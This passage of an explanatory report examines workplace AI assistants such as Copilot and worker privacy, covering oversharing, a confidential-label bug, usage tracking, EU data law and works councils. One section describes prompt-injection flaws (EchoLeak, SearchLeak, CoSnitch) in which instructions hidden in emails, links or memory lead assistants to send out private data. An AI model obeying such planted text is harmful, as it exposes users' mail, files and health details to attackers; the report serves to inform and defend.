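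These leakage rates are much lower than those in the office tasks, partly because the measure is stricter. Sharma and colleagues counted a detail only if the assistant stated all of it explicitly. A hint, such as a request for fully cooked meals that lets the recipient guess a pregnancy, would not count. The models were also poor at the task, and an assistant that leaves out most of what it should say has fewer chances to reveal private details.

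Some models leaked more in longer conversations. The small Qwen model's rate rose from about 1.6% after one turn to 4.9% after six, the threefold increase highlighted in the paper's abstract. Llama's rate rose by less than half, and a larger Qwen reasoning model's rate did not rise. Most models leaked the most in the first turn or two and less in each later turn, but the total still grew.

A prompt telling both assistants to complete the task at all costs raised leakage by 39% and the share of needed details they passed on by about 17%. The researchers report that a privacy prompt cut leakage by roughly 61% with almost no loss of needed details. That would be a much better trade-off than GPT-5's in the office tasks, but the averages behind the 61% are inconsistent with the other leakage rates in the paper, and the prompt barely affected several models.

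All these simulations used invented people, as did the *FORGETMENOT* test, which had two and in which Gemini put stored personal details into emails. The results show that models readily make such mistakes, but not how often assistants make them in ordinary use or how many users notice before the message goes out.

### Files that too many people can open

An assistant that follows access permissions can still reveal one employee's confidential information to a colleague. Copilot shows people only what their login already lets them open, but at many companies that is far more than anyone intended.

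John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, describes a fictional sketch posted on 1 December. An employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan around her job ending in February. But Michael Bargury, a founder of the security firm Zenity, told John that his firm has seen many cases in which AI agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had access to it.

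Bargury's statement is the closest thing in this area to a report that this has happened to real people, but it is weak evidence. He named no companies and gave no numbers or consequences, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents.

Bargury's account is plausible because the mechanism is simple. Files at a company that uses Microsoft 365 often sit in SharePoint, its system for shared folders and sites. Somebody shares a site with the whole company for convenience, creates a link that anyone can use, or adds a group to a folder and never reviews its members. This may do no harm for years, because nobody looks through thousands of folders on the off chance of finding something. An assistant searches them in seconds, and by meaning, so the person asking needn't know that the file exists. Bargury argues that companies have relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees, and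 that this effort doesn't deter agents.

Suppose the HR officer saves a list of staff on reduced hours, with the reasons, on a site that everyone can open. Tom asks his assistant who could cover the claims desk on Thursdays, and the answer mentions Karin's treatment. Tom did nothing wrong, and the permission check worked correctly, since he is allowed to open the list. Karin cannot prevent this by being careful with her own assistant, and she may never have had one.

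Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls oversharing the "single largest data security risk" for organisations that introduce Copilot. It adds that Copilot does not widen anyone's access but makes existing access far more visible. Microsoft recommends that administrators look for overshared sites, withdraw broad permissions and relabel files, and warns that this may inconvenience people who rely on those permissions. It also publishes a blueprint that spreads the work over the pilot, main rollout and later operation of Copilot.

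*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds said their organisation had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. Of those, 73% feared that it would bring up confidential information from inside the organisation. CoreView, which published the survey, sells tools for managing Microsoft 365 and benefits from this worry. The figures also reflect security leaders' fears and don't show what Copilot has revealed.

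### Confidential emails that Copilot summarised anyway

Employers can label an email as confidential and set rules that stop Copilot from processing it. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, those rules failed in early 2026, and Copilot Chat picked up labelled emails in people's Sent Items and Drafts folders, though not in their inboxes. Microsoft identified the fault on 21 January. TechRadar points out that a sent reply may contain the messages it answers, so some incoming mail was probably affected too.

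Microsoft blamed an error in its code and had released a fix by February. Fox News says the fault began on 21 January, but TechRadar says Microsoft first identified it that day, so the start date is unclear.

This fault affected real accounts, but the known harm is small. DIGIT reports that Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. The summaries went to the people who had written the emails. A support site for England's National Health Service suggested that the service had been affected, but the NHS told the BBC that the emails stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed, according to GMX.

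That defence is fair but incomplete. The employer had decided that an AI system should not process these emails at all, but one did. A summary could also have left a second copy of a confidential email in the user's chat history, where nobody thought to look for one. The protection Karin gets from a label such as "confidential" on her message to HR depends on software that can fail without her noticing.

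### Instructions hidden in other people's messages

A language model receives the user's question and the retrieved material as one text, so it has no fully reliable way to tell the user's instructions from material it should only read. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into an email, document or web page, and the assistant carries them out as if the user had given them. Adir Gruss of the security firm Aim Security compares such an assistant to a person who does everything he reads.

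Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and some way of sending data out. A work assistant that reads email meets the first two conditions as soon as it is connected, because anyone who knows the user's address can write to them. Vendors therefore try to block the ways data can be sent out, while attackers look for any that are still open.

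Researchers have found several such openings in Microsoft's assistants.

| Flaw | Product | Reported to Microsoft | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | By June 2025 |
| Reprompt | Personal Copilot | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot's search | Not public | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Personal Copilot | December 2025 | August 2026 |

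EchoLeak was the most alarming because an attacker only had to send an email, and the victim did not have to do anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that it put at risk whatever Copilot could reach, including emails, spreadsheets and chats. Gruss's team discovered the flaw and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May and had closed it by the time Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was a very long time, though he said the type of flaw was new and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft.

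SearchLeak required the victim to click a link once. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, it could have exposed emails, calendar entries, meeting notes and any files that Copilot had indexed. The most urgent danger was that an attacker might use one-time login codes and password-reset links in the inbox to get into other accounts. For somebody in Karin's position, the calendar and the HR thread would matter more, because she can't change her medical history the way she can change a password.

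Microsoft published its official notice about SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June. It rated the flaw critical, although the flaw scored 6.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed both flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

The researchers demonstrated that both attacks worked, but neither has a known victim. The notice records no exploitation of SearchLeak, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites a similar statement from Microsoft about EchoLeak. These assurances depend largely on Microsoft's own records, however. Gruss said that EchoLeak also hid the source of the instructions from the user, so a victim might not have noticed anything to report.

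Fixing each flaw does not remove the underlying weakness. Microsoft had already tried to block attacks like EchoLeak at several points, and Gruss says these measures failed because AI is unpredictable and there are many routes to defend. He thinks a lasting solution needs either models that separate instructions from data more reliably or strict controls in the surrounding software. His firm sells such protection, but SearchLeak, a flaw found a year later in the same product family, supports his view. Varonis, the firm that discovered it, advises employers to reduce how much Copilot indexes so that the next flaw exposes less.

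Personal accounts have had the same problem. CoSnitch affected only the consumer version of Copilot, according to United Nations University. It let an attacker plant instructions in the assistant's memory that could influence its later answers or make it play down genuine security warnings. Changing the password or signing out did not remove the instructions. Users had to review and reset the memory settings, which few people do.

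## Does the assistant serve the worker or the employer?

Karin's employer chose her assistant and pays for it, but most of the time that does her no harm because she and her employer want the same things. They want her to spend less time on email, and they want to keep attackers out of customers' files and stop colleagues from finding the list of staff on reduced hours.

Karin and Dana may disagree about how to use the time the assistant saves, among other things. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, Copilot cut the time people spent on email. Karin might want to use the hours saved to stop earlier on Fridays, while Dana might want to give her more files.

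| Subject | What would suit Karin | What might suit the company |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Fewer files | The same files, finished faster |
| Pay | Proof that she closes more claims than better-paid colleagues | No comparison of salaries |
| Job search | Help with her CV | Early warning that she may leave |
| Complaint about Dana | A dated record, and advice on where to take it | A quiet settlement within the team |
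| Know-how | Her notes on difficult claims go with her | The notes stay for her successor |

A far-sighted employer might agree with Karin about workload, because replacing an experienced claims handler could cost more than giving her a lighter caseload. They are less likely to agree about a job search, since the company benefits from finding out early while Karin is better off keeping it private.

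### What the employer can reasonably ask for

An insurance company holds customers' medical and financial records and has to protect them from staff as well as outsiders. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) lists the purposes of email monitoring as preventing harassment, phishing and misuse of company email. Some companies also analyse activity logs to reconstruct insider attacks.

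Employment, pension, tax and audit rules may also require a company to keep data that a worker wants deleted, as Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues point out in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026). Keeping records can protect workers too. If Dana bullied Karin in chat and then deleted the messages, Karin would want an investigator to be able to find them.

*My Privacy for their Security* (2022), a study of employees' views on security software, treats employers' reasons for collecting security data as better justified than their reasons for using "bossware", software that measures staff productivity. The researchers' judgement is sensible, because an employer can protect customers' records without knowing how long an employee spends on email.

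The same data can serve both the worker and the employer. *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes Arianna Anaya, who taught writing at a college. Her students handed in essays, often about abuse or family trauma, through the college's learning software. Anaya discovered that an administrator was reading the essays and her comments. A colleague who had printed out the comments criticised her casual tone. A few months later the college did not renew her contract, although she doesn't know exactly why.

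### How the advice can lean

An assistant's advice can be biased without anyone lying. The language model receives instructions from the vendor along with Karin's question, and a company that builds its own assistant on a vendor's model can add more. Karin would not normally see these instructions. Suppose the assistant has found three ways to change her week, with these hypothetical effects.

| Option | Files finished per week | Hours worked per week |
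|---|---|---|
| Answer email only twice a day | +1 | −2 |
| Catch up on Friday evenings | +3 | +3 |
| Ask Dana for a smaller caseload | −3 | −5 |

If the assistant is told to raise output, it should recommend Friday evenings, and if it is told to protect Karin's time, it should recommend the smaller caseload. Given both instructions, it might choose the email rule, the only option that improves both figures. Each answer would be accurate and sound helpful, so Karin couldn't tell from the advice that other instructions would have changed it, and she can't consider an option that the assistant never mentions.

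This example shows how a bias could arise, but not how often it does. Nepal and colleagues gave all participants the same coaching agent with the same instructions, so their trial doesn't show how much the instructions mattered. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same worker's data and question under two sets of instructions, then asking workers whether they noticed a difference.

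Advice can also favor the employer because of what the company chooses to measure. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist whom Bussewitz interviewed, advised patients with chronic illnesses and often needed interpreters. Her employer tracked the length of her appointments and asked in performance reviews why she took so long. An assistant that had only those figures would probably have recommended shorter appointments.

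Some products both advise and monitor workers. In 2026, Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot for its employees' headsets. Patty tells them when a soda fountain is running low and tracks whether cashiers forget to say please and thank you, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026).

A personal account removes the employer's instructions from the prompt, but the advice can be biased in another way. If Karin types in her complaint, the assistant has only her side of the quarrel with Dana. Its advice may not account for the colleagues who would have to take over her files.

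### From personal figures to management reports

Microsoft released a tool called Productivity Score in October 2020, when many people had recently started working from home. It combined measures such as email use and network connections into a single score for the company. Silicon UK reported that, by default, it also let managers look up how much individual employees took part in group chats, sent emails or worked on shared documents. One critic called it a "full-fledged workplace surveillance tool".

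On 1 December, after about a week of criticism, Microsoft (2020) withdrew the reports that showed users' names beside their actions over a 28-day period. The tool then gave only company-wide figures for communication, meetings, shared documents, teamwork and mobility. Three technical categories, including network connectivity, kept device identifiers so that IT staff could fix faults.

Microsoft said there had been "some confusion" about the tool and that it had never designed it to score individuals. The overall score, from 0 to 800 points, did describe the whole company. But the product had also contained people's names, so the critics had identified a real problem.

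Microsoft says Viva Insights now shows a worker's own figures only to that worker, while managers see team figures with noise added to hide individuals. Managers can also see how their teams use Copilot. To see team figures, a manager needs a team of at least five, counting the manager and everyone below them, according to Microsoft's *Configure manager settings*. Microsoft also hides weeks in which fewer than five people were active.

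When Microsoft introduced the Copilot team view, it set the default minimum at ten people and gave eligible managers access automatically. It then dropped the requirement that managers hold a Viva Insights licence, starting in mid-July, according to *Copilot Analytics* (2026), its notice to administrators. The feature is on by default for companies with at least 50 licences for Copilot or Viva Insights. Microsoft advised these companies to involve their works council, an elected body that represents employees, if they have one.

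The team view is much better for Karin than the 2020 design because it doesn't let Dana look up Karin's figures. But a team average can still put pressure on the whole team. Microsoft's *New benchmarks to compare Copilot usage across organizations* (2025) announced comparisons between groups within a company and with similar companies. If the claims team came out low, Dana could tell everyone on it to use Copilot more without knowing who had lowered the average. A 2026 notice reproduced in itelio's *Copilot Analytics* describes another dashboard, which shows managers how their teams use AI agents.

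### Counting prompts

Administrators can still get reports on individuals, but these now cover each person's use of AI. Microsoft's *New usage intensity metrics available in admin center report* (October 2025) said administrators would be able to see how many prompts each Copilot user had submitted and on how many days. A similar report on people who use Copilot Chat without a paid licence gives the date each person last used Copilot in each app and can cover up to 180 days, according to Microsoft.

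The reports hide names by default, but administrators can choose to show them. The reports contain counts, not the text of prompts. An employer has a fair reason to check whether anyone uses software it pays for, but the counts don't show whether the prompts were useful.

Some employers have used figures on AI use to judge staff. In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture began recording how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools each week. It told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). The Decoder reported that Accenture exempted staff in 12 European countries.

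A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by their use of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Fortune (2026) reported that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That averages more than 700 million per worker, far more than anyone could read or type in that time.

The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said it had not asked for this. But Meta also had an official dashboard of token use for software engineers, and had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, according to an earlier report by Fortune (2026). Meta later told engineers that it would not use adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate their impact.

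Amazon told employees that their token use would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers watched it anyway, and workers can't easily check such a promise. Fortune also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that workers feel this pressure even when AI slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) describes workers who exaggerate their AI skills for fear of losing their jobs. Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, grades employees on AI but tries to avoid one such incentive by giving no credit for time saved, according to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026).

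Tracking usage also weakens a worker's simplest protection, using the assistant less. If Karin's promotion depended on regular use, her best defence would be to ask only about things she didn't mind her employer reading. The tracking would then record plenty of activity, but she would be withholding what the assistant needed to give her good advice.

### Monitoring apps that pass data on

Data about workers can also reach third parties. In a study published in May 2026, researchers from Northeastern University, Vanderbilt University and the University of California, Berkeley tested nine monitoring products, including Hubstaff, Deputy and Time Doctor 2. CVS Pharmacy and Dunkin' are among the companies that use such products, according to Northeastern Global News (2026).

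For *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026), researchers signed up as an employer, set up accounts for a boss and a worker, and captured what the websites and apps sent out. All nine products sent identifying details, such as names, email addresses and employers, to outside companies. The researchers counted 121 separate cases, with recipients including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. Web browsers accounted for 104 cases and mobile apps for 39, with some overlap.

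The products also sent information about online activity, such as IP addresses and pages visited, to 145 outside domains, with each product contacting between 14 and 54. Three could track a worker's precise location at any time, even with the app in the background, and three could require workers to grant access to their phone's motion sensors before clocking in. Only two of the nine companies named any outside recipients in their public documents, and both lists were incomplete.

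The researchers watched the traffic directly, so these findings are strong evidence of what the products sent, but not of what the recipients did with it. The 145 domains include the payment company Stripe, which may have an ordinary reason to receive some data. Northeastern University summarised the recipients as "hundreds of outside data brokers and big tech companies", which goes further than the counts in the study. Deputy told The Verge (2026) that it works only with trusted operational and infrastructure providers. Seven of the others did not immediately respond.

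The study did not test work assistants such as Copilot or Gemini, so it can't show that they send data out this way. It is still a useful warning about trusting an employer's choice of software. Of the 121 cases, 76 involved managers' data and 45 involved other workers' data. An employer that bought one of the products it did test to watch its staff was also exposing its managers' data, probably without knowing it.

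### A copy of the manager

Karin may one day take her questions to an AI version of Dana. Some executives, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, have already released AI avatars of themselves. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what it calls manager clone agents, AI stand-ins trained on a manager's communications and decisions that might attend meetings, answer questions or approve leave. In six workshops, 13 managers and 10 workers wrote short stories about such agents and discussed them.

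Participants expected some benefits for workers, such as quick answers and less fear of bothering a busy boss. One worker had struggled to explain her visa to a manager, who then had to explain it to his own manager and to HR. Participants thought an agent could remember the details and pass them on. This would save her from repeating herself, but a system that represents her boss would also hold her immigration history and pass it to more senior managers.

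One manager expected people to be more open with the clone of somebody they knew than with a generic agent. That would be a reason for Karin to be cautious, because Dana is the person she least wants to know about her treatment. Another manager, a company vice president, thought workers might feel they had two bosses, one of whom "keeps asking endless questions". A junior programmer expected to take the blame if she followed the agent's advice and it went wrong.

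Participants wanted clear agreement on where such agents could be used, and suggested a protected right to ask for a human instead. They disagreed about the details. The vice president thought an agent could take over introducing new staff, while a worker early in her career wanted a person to do it.

The workshops are useful for finding worries that a survey might miss, but they can't show how common those worries are or whether they would come true. Participants were writing fiction about systems that most of them had never used.

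### Who keeps Karin's methods?

Suppose Karin has learned over the years to spot claims that will stall. She teaches this to her AI assistant by correcting its drafts and saving examples. If she resigns, she keeps the knowledge but loses the prompts, examples and notes, which her employer may go on using.

Ekelhart and colleagues call this expertise capture. It happens when a worker contributes judgement, an AI system stores it in a lasting form, and the organisation controls the result after she leaves. They argue that it differs from surveillance because the employer would keep the know-how even if all monitoring stopped. Their framework has four stages, which would affect one of Karin's corrections as follows.

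| Stage | What happens to the correction | Can the company remove it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicative | The system logs it, copies it and indexes it for search | Usually, if the company has tracked the copies |
| Derivative | The system turns it into a summary or example, perhaps mixed with other people's work | With difficulty |
| Parametric | The company trains a model on it | Rarely, without retraining the model |
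| Propagative | A later model learns from the first one | Deleting the original may have no effect |

A retention policy has limited effect if a company trains a model on its logs before deleting them. For example, a model trained on the logs in the second week keeps what it learned even if the company deletes them after 90 days.

Ekelhart and colleagues cite a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose assistant had learned from the conversations of successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most. This benefited the company and its newer staff, but it could weaken the skilled workers' case for higher pay, because their know-how helped their colleagues perform more like them.

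The employer also has a good claim. It paid for Karin's time, supplied the cases she learned from and has to protect the customers whose details are in her notes. Ekelhart and colleagues accept that neither side can claim sole ownership. They propose that systems record who contributed each item when storing it, so that the company can list a departing worker's contributions and let her take the parts that are hers. A note could be split into a general lesson, such as "claims with two medical reports usually stall", and the customer's case that prompted it. They don't know whether software can do this reliably.

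Their paper is an argument and does not measure how often capture occurs. Each user has separate Copilot memories, so Karin's successor would not automatically inherit hers. The company would have to build something shared, such as an agent that works from her approved examples. Some companies are collecting material to build such agents. In April 2026, CNBC reported that Meta was recording employees' keystrokes to train AI agents.

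Capture can also backfire on the employer. Ekelhart and colleagues warn that workers who expect the assistant to weaken their bargaining position may hold back what they know, or move their work to personal AI assistants outside the company's control. Karin's customers' details might then leave the company's control too.

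## Can a worker freely agree to this, or refuse?

Karin's company added Copilot to her Outlook without asking whether she wanted it. She can ignore it, but her colleagues' assistants can still find the messages she sent them, and the transcript of a team meeting still contains what she said. If her company rewarded AI use, as Accenture does in promotions to leadership, ignoring Copilot could also hurt her career.

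A worker who could have refused has less reason to complain about her privacy afterwards. But Karin depends on her employer for her income, and she may not want to be the only claims handler who objects. Even if the company would never punish her for refusing, it can't easily convince her of that. European law therefore gives little weight to a worker's consent and relies on other limits, while American law often accepts consent.

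### What counts as consent in Europe

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers most use of personal data by organisations in the EU. Under Article 4(11), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or another clear action. Article 7 requires the organisation to be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Recital 43, part of the law's explanatory introduction, rules out consent where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, such as when the organisation is a public authority. Employers are an obvious candidate for this exclusion too, but the recital makes it depend on the circumstances of each case.

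If Karin's company did ask her to click "I agree", whether she clicked freely would depend on what happened to people who didn't. Her consent would hardly be specific, because the searches would depend on questions she hadn't asked yet. Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, explains that the law excludes blanket consent to an unmanageable number of future uses.

It would also be hard to inform her properly. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), by the Danish government agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, takes 245 pages to assess what Copilot does with personal data. A draft assessment by the British data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), is 169 pages long, and few claims handlers would read either document before agreeing.

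In 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities, considered consent "highly unlikely" to be a legal basis for processing data at work unless employees can refuse without suffering for it, according to a law firm's summary, Wikborg Rein's *The WP29 Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2018). The group's own *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017) adds that default settings don't count as consent, because consent requires an active choice.

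By that standard, Copilot's Work Insights feature does not obtain workers' consent, because an administrator's setting cannot express Karin's wishes. When Microsoft calls that setting consent, it may mean only that her employer, as Microsoft's customer, has authorised the use.

Free consent at work is possible. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on consent give the example of an employer who asks staff whether they mind appearing in the background while a crew films in their office. Anyone who minds gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends. By the same standard, a claims handler who declined an AI assistant would keep a manageable workload and the same chance of promotion. A company could arrange that in a small trial, but it becomes harder once managers expect everyone to work as fast as the people with Copilot.

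Under German law, an employee's consent may count as free if it brings her a legal or economic advantage, or if she and her employer want the same thing. Consent to an assistant that reduces her time on email might qualify, but consent to one that warned the company about her job search would not.

### Grounds other than consent

Consent is only one of six lawful grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, so a company that can't rely on it may still be able to use the assistant. Another ground covers whatever is necessary to carry out a contract with the person. This lets a company use a worker's bank details to pay her, but it doesn't cover having an assistant read her chats, because the company can employ her without that. A legal duty can justify keeping certain records. For productivity advice, a private employer would normally have to rely on another of the six grounds, its "legitimate interests".

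The legitimate interests ground has a three-part test. The company must have a legitimate interest, the use of the data must be necessary for it, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. The company's interest in helping staff finish their work is legitimate, so the result depends on the other two parts.

| Use of Karin's data | Is it necessary? | What weighs against it | Likely result |
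|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant searches her mailbox when she asks a question, and answers only her | Often, if the answer could be anywhere | The HR thread and Tom's messages may enter the prompt | Probably lawful, with clear notice and short retention |
| The assistant builds a memory from her chats and emails in the background | Doubtful, since a live search could answer many of the same questions | A lasting profile that she may not know about | Uncertain; easier to defend if she has to turn it on |
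| A compliance officer reads her chats after a specific complaint | Yes, if the search is narrow | The chats may mention her treatment | Probably lawful, with limits on the search |
| Dana receives a list of staff who seem burnt out | No, since an anonymous survey could show whether the team is overworked | Guesses about health, many of them wrong, that could damage careers | Unlawful |

These are estimates, and a court could weigh the same facts differently. The employer's case is weak on necessity, because none of the trials of coaching agents or Copilot showed that an assistant needs the content of Karin's mail to advise her.

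The HR thread also raises a problem under Article 9, which prohibits using data about health, religion, union membership and some other matters unless an exception from a separate list applies. That list does not include legitimate interests. The exception for duties under employment law can cover HR's use of the thread to arrange Karin's leave, but it does not obviously cover an assistant that retrieves the thread to explain her unfinished work.

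In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data can cover a whole dataset if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them. Read strictly, this would also cause trouble for ordinary company email, since company mail servers hold sick notes. An employer could reply that mail software has always found old emails for the people who received them. This defence is reasonable for live search but weaker for a memory that turns the email into a lasting note about Karin's health.

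Article 21 is the closest the GDPR comes to a right to refuse. When a company relies on legitimate interests, a person can object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the company must stop processing her data unless it has compelling reasons that override hers. Karin could object to Copilot's memory because of her treatment, but she might have to disclose the treatment to explain her objection.

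### Limits that employers cannot negotiate away

Article 88 lets countries write more specific rules for data at work, and lets employers and employee representatives do so in collective agreements. The EU Court of Justice has limited how far such agreements can go.

A German company, K GmbH, agreed with its works council to send certain data to its parent company to test the personnel software Workday. According to PwC's *Compensation for breach of GDPR in case of works agreement*, an employee complained that the company had sent more than the agreement mentioned, including his private contact details, pay, tax number, nationality and marital status. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *MK v K GmbH* (2024, case C-65/23) that such agreements must respect the GDPR's general principles, its list of lawful grounds and its protection of sensitive data. National courts can review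 the agreements in full, and LexBlog reports that the judges left employers and works councils no discretion outside that review.

Karin's works council therefore could not legalise an assistant that otherwise broke the GDPR. Compensation can be small, though. Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of national rulings. The German court did not need to apply the new ruling because the employee had narrowed his claim to the data that the agreement did not cover, according to *Germany*, a note on the case by the law firm Bird & Bird.

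The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court whose rulings also bind Britain, considered whether an employer could read a worker's private messages in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company, which banned personal use of its equipment, recorded his messages for just over a week in July 2007. It then confronted him with 45 pages of transcripts, including intimate exchanges with his fiancée, and dismissed him.

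The court's Grand Chamber found by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect Bărbulescu's private life and correspondence. He knew about the ban, but the Romanian courts had not established whether he knew in advance that the company might read the content of his messages. The judges wrote that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". They told national courts to check whether the employer gave notice, how much it read, whether its reasons justified reading the content, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what happened to the worker and what safeguards he had.

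By this reasoning, a rule against using Copilot for private matters would not by itself entitle Karin's company to read what she typed about her treatment. A clear notice that compliance staff can read prompts would strengthen the company's position, but the company would still need a good reason to read hers. The case concerned people reading messages, so it does not settle whether an assistant intrudes on Karin's correspondence when it searches her mail and gives its answers only to her.

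### What the AI Act adds

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm, so it doesn't cover an assistant that infers emotions only from what people write. Under the guidelines, the exceptions don't cover systems meant to detect burnout or depression at work.

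An EU employer might therefore break the law by using a system like AdaptAI, the prototype that estimates stress from heartbeats. An employer probably would not break it by using an assistant to infer from the wording of Karin's emails that she was close to burnout, because the words of an email are not biometric data. The GDPR would still apply to that inference.

The Act also classes some employment systems as high-risk, including those intended to support decisions on hiring, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. An assistant that answers Karin's own questions does not clearly fall into this category, but one that her company adapted to rank claims handlers would. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

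These duties start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them days before they were due to take effect in August 2026. It also exempts systems on the market or in use before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Different terms apply to systems intended for public authorities.

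### When a works council objects

A works council can object on behalf of workers who wouldn't dare to do so alone, but its power varies by country. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, according to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Covington.

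An assistant can meet this condition even if nobody plans to monitor anyone. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, a commentary from another law firm, points out that Copilot's meeting minutes show who said what. If the employer and the council cannot agree, they go to a conciliation committee. The council can have an expert examine the system at the employer's expense, and can ask a court to stop the rollout. Covington adds that a court may find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on a system the council had not approved.

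This protection has gaps. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court considered an employer that let staff use ChatGPT voluntarily, through a browser and with private accounts. The court found no violation of the council's rights because it saw no risk of surveillance, Bird & Bird reports. A company could therefore avoid negotiations by leaving Karin to use her own ChatGPT account. The company would not see her chats, but she might send customers' details to a vendor with which it has no contract.

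German works councils also have no enforceable say over data protection as such, according to Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025), which describes a ruling from Hesse. Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI, so some of the rights in Covington's guide may change.

French councils have a weaker right, but courts have enforced it firmly. Companies with at least 50 employees must finish consulting the council before they introduce new technology, though they can disregard its opinion. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended several AI tools that a company had introduced during the consultation. The court rejected the company's claim that this was a pilot phase, according to National Law Review's *Deployment of AI in the Workplace in France* (2025). Ogletree Deakins adds that the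 phase had lasted several months and that all the employees concerned had used the tools at least partially.

Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) describes a ruling by the Paris Court of Appeal. A specialist media company had set rules for using tools such as ChatGPT and had given its editorial staff an in-house assistant that transcribed recordings, corrected text and suggested headlines. On 21 May 2026, the court suspended the tools until the company had consulted its workers' council. The company had to do this even though AI was already common elsewhere and some employees had started using it on their own initiative. The dispute looks like the one in L&E Global's *France* (2025), in which a court in Créteil told a trade press company to consult its council before deploying AI tools.

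In a case about Copilot, a lower court in Paris reached a different result. In February 2026 it annulled a council's decision to appoint an expert to examine a four-month trial, according to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*. The trial was voluntary, the company had not yet decided on a full rollout, and the court thought the effect on working conditions was very limited. The council had argued that Copilot would significantly change working conditions. CMS thinks it would also have lost if it had argued that Copilot was a new technology. The appeal court later read "new technology" more broadly, which makes that less certain, although the tools in its case were likely to change employees' work considerably.

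In both the Hamburg and Paris cases, workers' volunteering weakened the council's position. Data protection authorities are much more sceptical that workers volunteer freely. An employer could therefore avoid consultation because its staff chose to join a trial, even if a regulator would not accept that choice as consent.

### What official assessments of Copilot found

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and remedies, before an organisation uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) using Microsoft 365 as an example*, companies regularly need one for Microsoft 365 because it handles data on a large scale and regulators consider employees dependent on their employers.

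The Dutch government's assessment of Copilot in December 2024 found four high risks. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo from the team that negotiates with Microsoft for the government, traced them mainly to Microsoft's failure to explain how it used personal data. As a result, people could not fully exercise their right to see their data, and organisations could not ensure its accuracy or control the data that Microsoft said it needed to run Copilot. The team concluded that nobody could yet use Copilot lawfully, though manageable pilots could continue. In early 2025 Amsterdam dropped a planned pilot, according to Privacy-Web (2025).

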